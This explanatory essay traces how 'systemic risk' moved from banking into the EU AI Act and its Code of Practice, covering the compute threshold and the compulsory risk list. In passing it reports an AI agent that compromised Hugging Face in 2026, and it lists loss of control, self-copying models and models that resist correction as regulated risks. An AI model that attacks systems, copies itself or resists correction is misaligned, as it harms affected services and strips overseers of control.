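# What "systemic risk" means in AI law and AI safety research

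## Where the term comes from and how it reached AI

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that a whole system breaks down, not just one of its parts. Writers on artificial intelligence now use it in at least three ways. The European Union's 2024 AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products). The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by an international group of scientists, uses the term for harms that result from the wide use of capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. Other researchers stay close to the financial meaning and use the term for failures that spread between connected parts of a system or strike many parts at once.

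People who agree about how dangerous a model is can still classify the danger differently, depending on what they mean by "systemic risk". Suppose that a model gives a would-be terrorist useful help with a biological weapon. Under the AI Act, this is a systemic risk. The International AI Safety Report classifies it as malicious use, a category separate from systemic risks. An economist who uses the term as it applies to banks would first ask what the system is and how failure spreads through it, which is not obvious in this case.

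### Banks that fail together

A bank keeps only a small share of its deposits as cash. If enough depositors want their money on the same day, the bank cannot pay them, even when most of its loans are sound. Banks also lend to one another and hold each other's deposits, so a default at one can leave another short of funds. In *Systemic Risk*, Schwarcz (2008) treats the bank run as the classic case and the Great Depression as its clearest illustration. About two thousand American banks failed each year from 1930 to 1933. Researchers dispute how many of them failed because of other banks. One estimate he cites attributes between a third and a half of the failures to contagion and chains of illiquidity, while another study finds that most of the banks failed because of their own problems.

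A much smaller failure led central bankers to think about payment systems. In 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt at the end of the German business day. Other banks had already paid it marks in exchange for dollars due in New York some hours later, and the dollars never came. Kaufman and Scott (2003) point out in *What Is Systemic Risk* that no other bank failed as a result. Bankers still use the term "Herstatt risk" for the risk of paying out one currency and not receiving the other.

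The Bank for International Settlements' *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes* (1990), usually called the Lamfalussy Report after the committee's chairman, covered that kind of exposure. The committee defined systemic risk as the risk that one institution fails or runs out of cash, cannot pay what it owes on time, and so causes others to fail or run out of cash. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, date the concept's entry into policy to this report.

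The committee was studying netting, in which banks that owe each other many payments add them up and settle only the balance. In some cases this can cut the value of payments by 80 percent or more. But when many banks net through one central body, they all depend on that body, and under some loss-sharing rules a default can cost money to banks that never dealt with the defaulter. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time might find every exposure smaller than before and miss these risks. The committee therefore wanted a single authority to review each cross-border scheme as a whole. It also wanted every multilateral scheme to be able to complete the day's settlement even if the participant with the largest debt could not pay, which no bank can ensure by being prudent on its own.

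### A cascade in numbers

Whether a loss spreads depends largely on capital, the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts. Say that bank A owes 10 to bank B and repays nothing. B has assets of 100, counting the loan to A, and owes 92 to its only creditor, bank C, so its capital is 8. After A's default B has assets of 90 and still owes 92. B fails, and C receives 2 less than it was due. If C has capital of 1, it fails as well, although it never lent anything to A. If C has capital of 3, it absorbs the loss and carries on with 1. (In practice lawyers' fees and hurried sales would make C's loss larger.)

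Each bank in the chain passes on only the part of a loss that exceeds its capital. If a loss L reaches a bank with capital K, the bank passes on L − K when L is greater than K, and nothing otherwise. In the example, the loss starts at 10, but only 2 of it gets past B. C has capital of 3, so it absorbs that 2 and its lenders lose nothing. A cascade, in which the failure of one part causes the failure of the next, therefore needs either a very large first loss or thin capital at every bank along the chain.

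In a second case, B and C have no dealings with each other, but both have lent heavily to property developers in one region, and property prices there collapse. Both banks fail, as before, but neither failure causes the other. The banks had a common exposure, meaning they depended on the same thing. A limit on how much C may lend to B would have saved C in the first case but not in the second.

Kaufman and Scott found three ideas of systemic risk among writers on banking. Some writers mean a big shock that hits most of the system at nearly the same time, and they say little about how the shock reaches it. Others mean the chain reaction. The third idea is somewhere between these. After one bank fails, depositors and investors pull their money out of similar banks before they know whether those banks are in trouble. The first failure hurts the other banks because of what people infer from it,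 even though no debt connects them.

The evidence that Kaufman and Scott collected suggests that chain reactions of bank failures are rare. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had money in it. The government protected all of its creditors, but congressional staff estimated what would have happened otherwise. They found that 27 banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the estimated loss, and none if creditors had lost ten cents. A later simulation of the American interbank market for early 1998 produced similar results. At a loss rate of 40 percent, the failure of the largest borrower caused between two and six other banks to fail, which together held less than 1 percent of bank assets.

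Both exercises, like the example above, follow unpaid debts from bank to bank, so they cannot capture what frightened lenders do. Kaufman and Scott consider panics separately and conclude that investors sort sound banks from unsound ones quickly, often within a day or two. A few years earlier, in *The Myth of Systemic Risk* (1999), Kaufman had called systemic risk a "scare term" that regulators use to justify their own actions. All of this evidence predates 2008, and most of it concerns American commercial banks. It is good evidence that a chain of defaults is harder to start than the image of falling dominoes suggests, but weaker evidence about shocks that spread in other ways.

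### The definitions after 2008

Schwarcz published his article in 2008, shortly after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. His main criticism of earlier work was that it focused too much on banks, when companies were raising more and more of their money directly from investors in the capital markets. He illustrated the problem with the near-failure of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, in 1998. The Federal Reserve feared that if the fund defaulted, its trading partners would all rush to close their positions at once, prices would move sharply against everyone, and some markets might stop working for days. It therefore brokered a settlement. In that scenario, much of the harm comes from price changes, which can hurt even firms to which the fund owed nothing.

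He also argued that firms do not prevent this themselves because each firm gains from its own risk-taking but bears only part of the damage when the system fails. A herdsman deciding whether to put one more animal on a shared pasture faces a similar incentive. If he is right, supervising the system has a purpose even when every firm is acting sensibly in its own interest.

The EU followed similar reasoning when it set up the European Systemic Risk Board in 2010. The Board is responsible for "macro-prudential" oversight, which means watching the financial system as a whole, while other authorities supervise individual banks, insurers and markets. It collects information, ranks the risks it finds and issues warnings and recommendations. The Board uses the definition of systemic risk in Article 2(c) of *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010). Legislators reworded that definition in 2019.

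These definitions overlap, but they do not pick out the same events:

| Source | What has to be at risk | Does harm have to pass from one part to another? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank for International Settlements | Other institutions fail or run out of cash | Yes |
| Kaufman and Scott | "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components" | No, but most or all parts move together |
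| Schwarcz | A chain of failures or large losses, with "increases in the cost of capital or decreases in its availability" | Yes, after an economic shock |
| European Union, Article 2(c) | "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the real economy and the internal market | No |

A property slump that ruins many unconnected banks fits Kaufman and Scott's definition but not the one from 1990. Kaufman and Scott also quote a European analyst who worried less about one bank's failure causing others than about a large bank closing for months while officials value its assets. Even if no other bank failed, its customers could not reach their savings and would stop spending. This case could satisfy Article 2(c) because the real economy suffers, but Schwarcz would presumably exclude it because it lacks the chain his definition requires. Schwarcz also excludes ordinary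 market downturns, which he calls *systematic* risk, meaning risk that affects nearly everyone in a market and that no investor can diversify away.

Even the most admired of these definitions is hard to apply. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* calls Kaufman and Scott's definition probably the best to date but objects that "breakdown" is vague. For example, it would have been hard to say precisely whether the run on Northern Rock, a British bank, put the financial system at risk of a breakdown.

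Some of this untidiness carries over into writing on AI. Hacker and colleagues credit Schwarcz with a definition about successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets, and present it as a refinement from the 2008 crisis. But the wording is Kaufman's, from the 1990s. Schwarcz quotes it as one of three definitions he considers inconsistent with each other, then offers his own.

### Beyond finance

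By 2008 the term was already used outside banking. The OECD's *Emerging Systemic Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) applied it to any risk that affects the systems on which a society depends, such as health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also lists the report under the title *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century*, and that listing gives its five subjects as natural disasters, technological accidents, infectious diseases, food safety and terrorism. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, a legal study of the AI Act, highlights the report's point about technology, which is that closer connections help people respond to a disaster but also give accidents, diseases and attacks more ways to spread. His example is air travel, which brings help quickly but also carried COVID-19 around the world.

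The OECD also changed the meaning of the term. Central bankers in 1990 used "systemic" to describe how harm spreads, while the OECD uses it to describe what the harm hits. A flood that puts a country's hospitals out of action is a systemic risk in the OECD's sense even if the water reached each hospital separately. This wider sense includes important dangers that a banking definition would miss, but nobody can check it the way one can check a bank's loans against its capital.

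Scholars of risk governance, the study of how societies assess and handle risks, tried to put some structure back. The central figure is the risk researcher Ortwin Renn, whose work is closely bound up with the International Risk Governance Council, a body that advises on such questions. Carey, following Renn, gives four features of a systemic risk:

- **Complexity.** Many causes interact, so that it is hard to trace a given harm to any one of them.
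- **Uncertainty.** Even with a good account of the causes, nobody can predict precisely when the harm will occur or how large it will be.
- **Ambiguity.** People can accept the same findings and still disagree about what they mean.
- **Effects beyond the source.** Secondary and tertiary consequences reach other parts of society, as when an epidemic closes schools and parents cannot go to work.

The first three also appear in the Council's scheme for sorting risk problems, where the remaining type is simplicity, according to *Conceptualizing social risk in relation to climate change and assisted ecosystem adaptation*. *The social amplification of risk framework* traces the idea of ripple effects to separate work, to which Renn also contributed, on how the consequences of an accident spread through connected systems and through what people tell each other about the danger.

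Only the last feature has much to do with contagion between banks. The other three mostly describe how hard a risk is to understand, and a risk can be hard to understand without being able to bring down a system. The term is still used in this broad sense. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, a 2026 research agenda, recommends that assessors follow consequences across sectors and jurisdictions and allow for those to which they cannot assign a probability.

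### Into AI law

The term entered the AI Act late. The European Commission's original proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, and ChatGPT came out during the negotiations. People could use ChatGPT for almost anything, so it fitted badly into a law organised by use. According to Carey, the negotiators turned to what they first called foundation models or frontier models, settled on "general-purpose AI model" as the legal name, and added systemic risk to decide which of these models should carry additional duties.

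Carey argues that the term's meaning changed as it moved from finance to AI. In his account, systemic risk in finance arises inside the system, from the ties between institutions, whereas the risks of general-purpose models also come from outside, through a model's interaction with society. This contrast is a little too clean, since a shock to the banks can start with a war or a bad harvest, and two of the three ideas of systemic risk that Kaufman and Scott describe begin with an outside event. His point about scope is stronger. A bank supervisor knows roughly which institutions make up the system, but it is much less clear where the system ends once the possible harms include damage to democracy or fundamental rights.

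The Act's duties fall on the provider, which is the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. As a first test of which models are capable enough to count as posing systemic risk, legislators chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

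## The EU AI Act: risk tied to the most capable models

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65). According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, a risk must meet three conditions to be systemic. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", because of the models' reach or because of harm to certain public interests. And it must be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The definition does not mention training compute, although compute largely determines which general-purpose models carry the Act's heaviest duties.

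### What each condition adds

Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Even a widely used model therefore poses a systemic risk only if it might cause harm.

The capability condition depends on Article 3(64), under which a model has high-impact capabilities if it can do at least as much as the leading general-purpose models. The standard is relative to the best models at the time, and the Act contains no list of dangerous skills. If only the newest models can find a certain kind of software flaw, finding it is a high-impact capability, but it may not be one a few years later. The condition seems to exclude harms that any chatbot could cause, though lawyers disagree about how strictly to read "specific to", since older models can also write propaganda or discriminate against job applicants.

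The market condition sets a minimum scale. A model that gives bad advice to one shop's customers harms them but hardly affects the EU's single market. A significant impact can come from the models' reach, roughly the number of people and firms that use them, or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a provider must take a risk seriously even before the first accident. The list leaves out very little. It does not name the environment, but severe environmental damage would presumably count as harm to society.

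Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, helps courts interpret the law but imposes no duties of its own. Its examples of systemic risk, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 110*, include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, effects on democratic processes, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and harmful bias. According to the recital, systemic risk rises with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depends on how autonomous the model is, which tools it can use and how easily someone can remove its safeguards.

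Under the AI Act, "propagate" refers to a fault passing down from a model to the products that companies build on it, whereas in banking it refers to a loss passing from one bank to another. If a hospital's note-taking software, a bank's customer service and a law firm's drafting tool all run on the same model, a prompt that gets round the model's safeguards will probably work on all three, even though the hospital has no dealings with the bank. Hacker and colleagues call this "vertical" diffusion. A researcher who studies bank failures would call it a common exposure rather than a cascade, because no product causes another to fail. The value chain can also lie inside one company, since Article 3(68) counts a firm that builds a product on its own model as a "downstream provider". The propagation condition can therefore apply to a company that sells only its own chatbot.

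The last example of systemic risk in Recital 110 is closer to the financial idea. It is an event that sets off a chain reaction and harms a whole city or field of activity. But this is one example among many, and a risk can be systemic without a chain reaction.

In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) presents the incident as a real example of the systemic risk that the Act addresses. The incident easily fits the capability condition but fits the value-chain condition less well, since the agent attacked the platform directly and no customer's product passed anything on. It fits the second condition only if the word "can" means that possible spread is enough, for example because other products that use the same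 models might have the same ability.

### Which models count

Article 51 classifies models rather than risks. Only a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk, so a model that only forecasts the weather does not qualify, however much compute was used to train it.

The European Commission's *Article 51* places a general-purpose model in the stricter category if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators establish with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

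Capabilities are slow to measure, and experts can dispute the results, so Article 51(2) adds a shortcut. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The threshold is a total for all of training, but Carey describes it as operations per second. The same mistake appears even in official documents, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German article on the Commission's guidelines.

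Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the words or parts of words that the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

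| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Yes, barely |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

The largest of these corresponds to Meta's Llama 3 405B. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* gives the Austrian regulator's estimate for that model, which is also about 3.8 × 10^25. The two smaller cases show that crossing the threshold depends on more than size, since the same model crosses it if its developer trains it for longer.

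The rule of thumb covers only the main training run, while the threshold in Article 51(2) applies to the cumulative total. Carey includes fine-tuning and generating artificial training data in that total. A provider whose main run took 6.3 × 10^24 operations would therefore exceed the threshold if it used a little over 3.7 × 10^24 more for these purposes.

### Notification, rebuttal and duties

Training the 405-billion-parameter model would pass 10^25 floating-point operations after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through, and the developer could calculate this before training began. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met", so the provider of such a model cannot wait until launch to give notice.

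With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to show that the model's "specific characteristics" mean it presents no systemic risk despite its high-impact capabilities. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. If a provider never sends a notification, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of the model.

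Annex XIII contains the criteria for designation. Carey lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, compute, the kinds of input and output (text, images, speech), autonomy and the ability to take on new tasks, and reach, including a figure of 10,000 registered business users in the EU. He objects that nobody has said how to weigh these criteria or whether a model has to meet all of them. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. The Commission must also make sure that a list of the models in the category is public, except for trade secrets and other confidential information.

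All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of that article of the Act, sets out four more duties for providers in the stricter category. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level" from the model's development, release or use. They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. They can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code from July 2025.

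These duties have applied since August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to questions about their safety and security measures. The Commission has not named the companies, and a request for information does not mean that a company broke the law.

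### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

Article 51(1) appears to make high-impact capabilities sufficient for classifying a model as one with systemic risk, since the model need only meet "any" of the conditions. Hacker and colleagues reject this reading and argue that the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. They give the example of a highly advanced model with near-perfect safeguards. It could match the most capable models and still pose no large-scale risk, so it would be odd to call it a model with systemic risk.

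Article 52(2) gives good support to the view that high-impact capabilities alone do not settle whether a model presents systemic risk, because it lets a provider argue that a model with such capabilities presents none. But it allows this only "exceptionally", and the provider has to supply the proof. In practice, high-impact capabilities are probably enough to settle the question unless the provider shows otherwise.

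The Commission's guidelines may make the exception narrower still. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk. This helps a provider whose model used a lot of compute but turned out mediocre, but much less one whose model is very capable and is kept safe only by its safeguards. The latter would also have to address Recital 110, which lists the potential to remove safeguards among the factors that influence systemic risk.

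### A late addition next to "high-risk"

The Commission's 2021 proposal already had a category for dangerous AI, "high-risk", which is easily confused with "systemic risk". An AI system is high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring or credit scoring. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, the intended purpose is decisive. Adding a person to check the results does not remove the label, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

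A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so this test could not classify ChatGPT. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, therefore added a separate chapter for such models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In an undated earlier draft, copied in Algolia's *Article 52a*, the rule on systemic risk is Article 52a in "Title VIIIA", the kind of numbering that drafters use to insert a provision without renumbering the rest. The draft already has the two routes and the figure of 10^25. The negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release.

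According to the Parliament's summary, the final law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A product can fall under both sets of rules. If a company builds software for sorting job applications on one of the most advanced models, the software is a high-risk system and the model is one with systemic risk, so the company and the model's provider have separate duties. If the company used a small model, only the high-risk rules would apply. If it used the advanced model for something like writing birthday poems, the rules for the model would still apply, but the high-risk rules would not.

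Carey also points out that the Act has several levels of risk for AI systems, with duties that grow with the level, but only a binary classification for general-purpose models. A model just over the line therefore has the same legal duties as the most powerful one in the world.

### The case for starting with the model

A regulator who classifies AI by its use must wait to classify a general-purpose model, because its uses become clear only later. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine, which others can fit into civilian or military machines. The article's example is Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, whose skill at finding and exploiting software flaws seems to have come from a general ability to understand and change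 code. The model was dangerous even without anyone building a hacking product from it, and Anthropic restricted it to selected partners. At that stage, a law based only on use would have had little to apply to.

The provider is also the one that can repair the model. The hospital and the law firm in the earlier example can filter the model's output, but they usually cannot retrain it, so each would have to work around the same fault separately. A correction by the provider can reach all the products at once. The central bankers of 1990 paid special attention to netting bodies for a similar reason, since every bank in a scheme depended on the same body.

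This argument is weaker for models that anyone can download, because later fixes do not automatically reach the copies that other people already run. Arab48 notes that an open licence does not exempt the provider from the systemic-risk duties. Carey sees a further gap in the rules for companies that build on these models. They have few duties beyond transparency unless their product is on the high-risk list, although the harm often appears in the product.

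Compute is a practical measure because developers know the figure early. They have to secure chips and money before training starts, whereas benchmarks can only be run once the model exists. The threshold also spares small firms to some extent. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, so few companies will cross it unintentionally.

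### The dispute over the "Union market"

Hacker and colleagues consider it a mistake to require that a systemic risk have a significant impact on the Union market. The AI Act is based on Article 114 of the EU's main treaty, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market, and it borrows much from product safety law. "Union market" could therefore be read to cover only commercial interests. But discrimination against a minority violates people's dignity even if it has no visible effect on trade. False statements about private individuals and environmental damage from a model's energy use are also harmful regardless of their effect on trade. A provider could admit such harms and still deny that they have a significant impact on the market.

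They also doubt that the treaty required the condition. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the same legal basis but no such condition for its systemic risks.

Their own solution is to read "Union market" broadly, because EU law creates the market and fundamental rights are part of that law, so serious damage to those rights also damages the market. They admit that the wording does not prove this. Article 3(65) mentions negative effects on fundamental rights as a cause of the market impact, which suggests that a provider still has to find a further kind of impact.

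There is a good argument against the narrow reading. The definition names fundamental rights and society as a whole, and those words would add very little if only commercial losses counted. Many of the troubling cases also have economic effects. For example, a model that rejects qualified job applicants across Europe because of their origin affects the labour market. The market condition may only exclude local problems, much as Article 55 refers to risks "at Union level". False statements about one private person would remain a hard case, but they might be too small in scale to qualify anyway.

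How much this dispute matters depends on whether high-impact capabilities are enough for classification. If they are, the market condition affects only which risks providers have to assess, not which models the stricter rules cover. If Hacker and colleagues are right that a systemic risk must also be present, a narrow reading does more damage. A provider could then argue that its model should leave the category altogether because the harm it might cause has no significant effect on the market.

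### Compute as a proxy

Nobody thinks that arithmetic is dangerous in itself. Compute stands in for capability, and capability stands in for risk, and critics attack both steps.

Compute is only a loose guide to capability because some developers use it better than others. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* argues that an efficient model can reach more dangerous capabilities with less training compute than an inefficient one just above the threshold. Carey adds that developers can use more compute when the model answers a question, which may improve its performance without adding to the training total. On the link between capability and risk, Hacker and colleagues point out that a small model deeply embedded in critical infrastructure may deserve more attention than a huge one that is rarely built into other systems.

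The compute threshold is usually defended as one tool among several. It creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest under Article 52, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. This works fairly well for large models that turn out mediocre, because their providers have a strong incentive to contest the classification. The defence is less convincing for small models with dangerous capabilities. A provider must notify the Commission of high-impact capabilities even below 10^25 FLOP, but without a number to go by, it can easily persuade itself that its model falls short. The Commission then has to find the model on its own.

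The Act's high-risk rules may well cover a system that runs a small model in critical infrastructure, since critical infrastructure is one of the areas on the high-risk list. The Act leaves a gap mainly where a less advanced model does widespread harm through uses that the list omits.

The fixed threshold of 10^25 also becomes outdated, because Article 3(64) refers to the most advanced models, whose capabilities rise every year. Carey reports that around twenty-five models had passed the threshold by 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months. These models cannot all be among the most advanced in the ordinary sense, so the presumption covers more and more models that the definition was not written for.

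### The text now in force

France and Germany pushed early for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that prioritized a review of the threshold that year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April, Bertuzzi found, the Commission had still not committed to an update.

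*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Among other changes, it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In Article 3, it changed the definition of a safety component and added definitions of small and medium-sized companies, but it kept the 2024 definition of systemic risk. It also left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. The Commission's online copy of Article 51, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still has the 10^25 threshold.

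The Commission can change that figure without a new law. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, using a delegated act, a measure that adjusts the less essential parts of a law. The Commission cannot change Article 3(65) this way, so the Parliament and the Council would have to agree to any change to the "Union market" condition or the words "specific to".

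## The Code of Practice: which risks providers must assess

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not list them. A provider with only the Act would have to start from the definition in Article 3(65), which covers nearly any large harm specific to advanced capabilities. The Code of Practice names four risks that every provider following it must assess, and it sets out a procedure for finding others.

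Of the Code's three chapters, only the one on safety and security deals with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the Commission, wrote this chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

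OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral are among the signatories of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. A company that does not sign still has the duties of Article 55 and must show in some other way that it meets them. Under the safety chapter's terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

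### Five types of risk, and what makes them systemic

Appendix 1 of the chapter (Samwald et al.) begins with five types of risk, one for each interest that Article 3(65) protects: fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety, and society as a whole. They overlap, so an attack on a city's water supply would fall under at least three of them. The appendix also gives many examples for providers to draw on. Some also appear in Recital 110, such as major accidents and harm to democratic processes, while others have no direct counterpart there, such as public mental health, concentration of power and "non-human welfare".

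A harm of one of these types is a systemic risk only if it also has three "essential characteristics". These are the three conditions of Article 3(65), so anything unclear about them in the Act is equally unclear in the Code.

The Code introduces six "contributing characteristics". A provider considers whether (1) the risk grows with the model's capabilities, (2) the risk grows with the model's reach, (3) the harm could come too fast for safeguards, (4) the risk could set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction, (5) the damage would be hard or impossible to undo, and (6) a few people or events could cause disproportionate harm. No rule sets how many of these a risk must have, or what to do when they conflict.

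Central bankers in 1990 defined systemic risk entirely in terms of chain reactions, which are one of six considerations in the Code. Another consideration, whether the risk grows with a model's reach, is closer to how the International AI Safety Report uses the term. A risk could have neither feature and still be systemic under the Code if it has the three essential characteristics.

The appendix then lists the sources of such risks: fourteen capabilities (what a model can do), ten propensities (what it tends to do) and thirteen features of the model or its surroundings, such as the tools it can use, the number of its users and how easily someone can remove its safeguards. These sources usually matter in combination. A model that can write code to break into computers is more worrying if it also tends to resist correction, and more worrying still if it has open access to the internet. The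 propensities include discriminatory bias and a tendency to make up information. Samwald and colleagues therefore treat bias as a possible source of systemic risk, but it is not among the risks that every provider has to assess.

Those are the four "specified systemic risks" with which Appendix 1 ends:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model enables an attack or an accident, for example because it makes a weapon much easier for a newcomer to design or obtain.
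- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems, for example by finding flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

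The entries on weapons and cyberattacks refer to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" or raising the potential impact, so a provider has to compare what attackers could do with the model to what they could already do without it. A model that only repeats a chemistry textbook adds little. The four entries touch on fundamental rights only once, under manipulation, where the text mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. This wording does not cover a model that wrongly turns down job applicants, which violates their rights without manipulating anyone.

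### How Measure 2.1 brings in other risks

Measure 2.1 of the Code has two parts. One adds the four specified risks to every provider's list. The other is a three-step search. The provider first compiles the risks that could stem from its model and might be systemic, starting from the five types. It then analyses their characteristics and sources, and finally uses that analysis to decide which are systemic.

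Suppose a provider learns from its usage data that many lonely people talk to its chatbot for hours a day. Public mental health is one of the examples in Appendix 1, so the provider should put this risk on its first list. In the analysis, it finds that the risk grows with the number of users and that the harm may be hard to reverse. It must then decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and the procedure allows either answer. The provider might drop the risk because people also grew attached to much older chatbots, while a competitor with the same data might keep it, reasoning that only the newest models can keep up a convincing friendship for months.

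Neither of them could drop cyber offence in this way, even for a model that is bad at finding software flaws, but they could assess the risk and conclude that it is low enough to accept.

Dropping a risk at this stage saves the provider a lot of work. For each remaining risk, the provider must write scenarios of how the harm might occur, test the model, estimate the risk and keep monitoring after release. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the process. It must complete the full process at least once before the model reaches the market.

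The provider makes all these decisions, but within limits. When it compiles its first list, it must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel (the Act's body of independent experts) and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed. This is a weaker duty than having to assess what it takes into account. Signatories also accept that they should interpret Appendix 1 in good faith. Because the Code adopts the precautionary principle, they should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they look for risks, and should not leave a risk out merely because it is unproven.

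### How the compulsory list came to have four entries

The drafters planned a taxonomy of risks from the start. COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), a form for comments on the first draft, has a separate section for the "Taxonomy of systemic risks". Karathanasis (2025), in *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the GPAI Code of Practice*, examined a version of the taxonomy in which discrimination was a separate category, alongside cyber offences and loss of control.

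By the third draft, in March 2025, the compulsory list contained the four risks that are in the final Code. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) is an outside study for the Commission's research centre. It uses that draft and names the same four as risks that "must always be assessed". It mentions discriminatory bias only as a possible source of risk.

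The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had sixteen commitments specifically for providers of models with systemic risk, while the final version of the chapter has ten. The third draft also dropped key performance indicators, which would have measured each company against set targets, and strengthened the reporting duties instead.

When the final Code came out in July 2025, its chairs and vice-chairs issued a statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They wrote that the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk is that the risk must be specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. They had written the chapter for only five to fifteen companies, and they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. They did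 not mention discrimination, but their principle counts against requiring providers to assess it, because much weaker models can also sort job applicants unfairly.

Hacker and colleagues, by contrast, count discrimination at scale among the systemic risks that the AI Act overlooks, and see no reason why such a harm should be systemic only when it comes from a frontier model. The Act gives them some support, since Article 3(65) names fundamental rights and Recital 110 mentions harmful bias.

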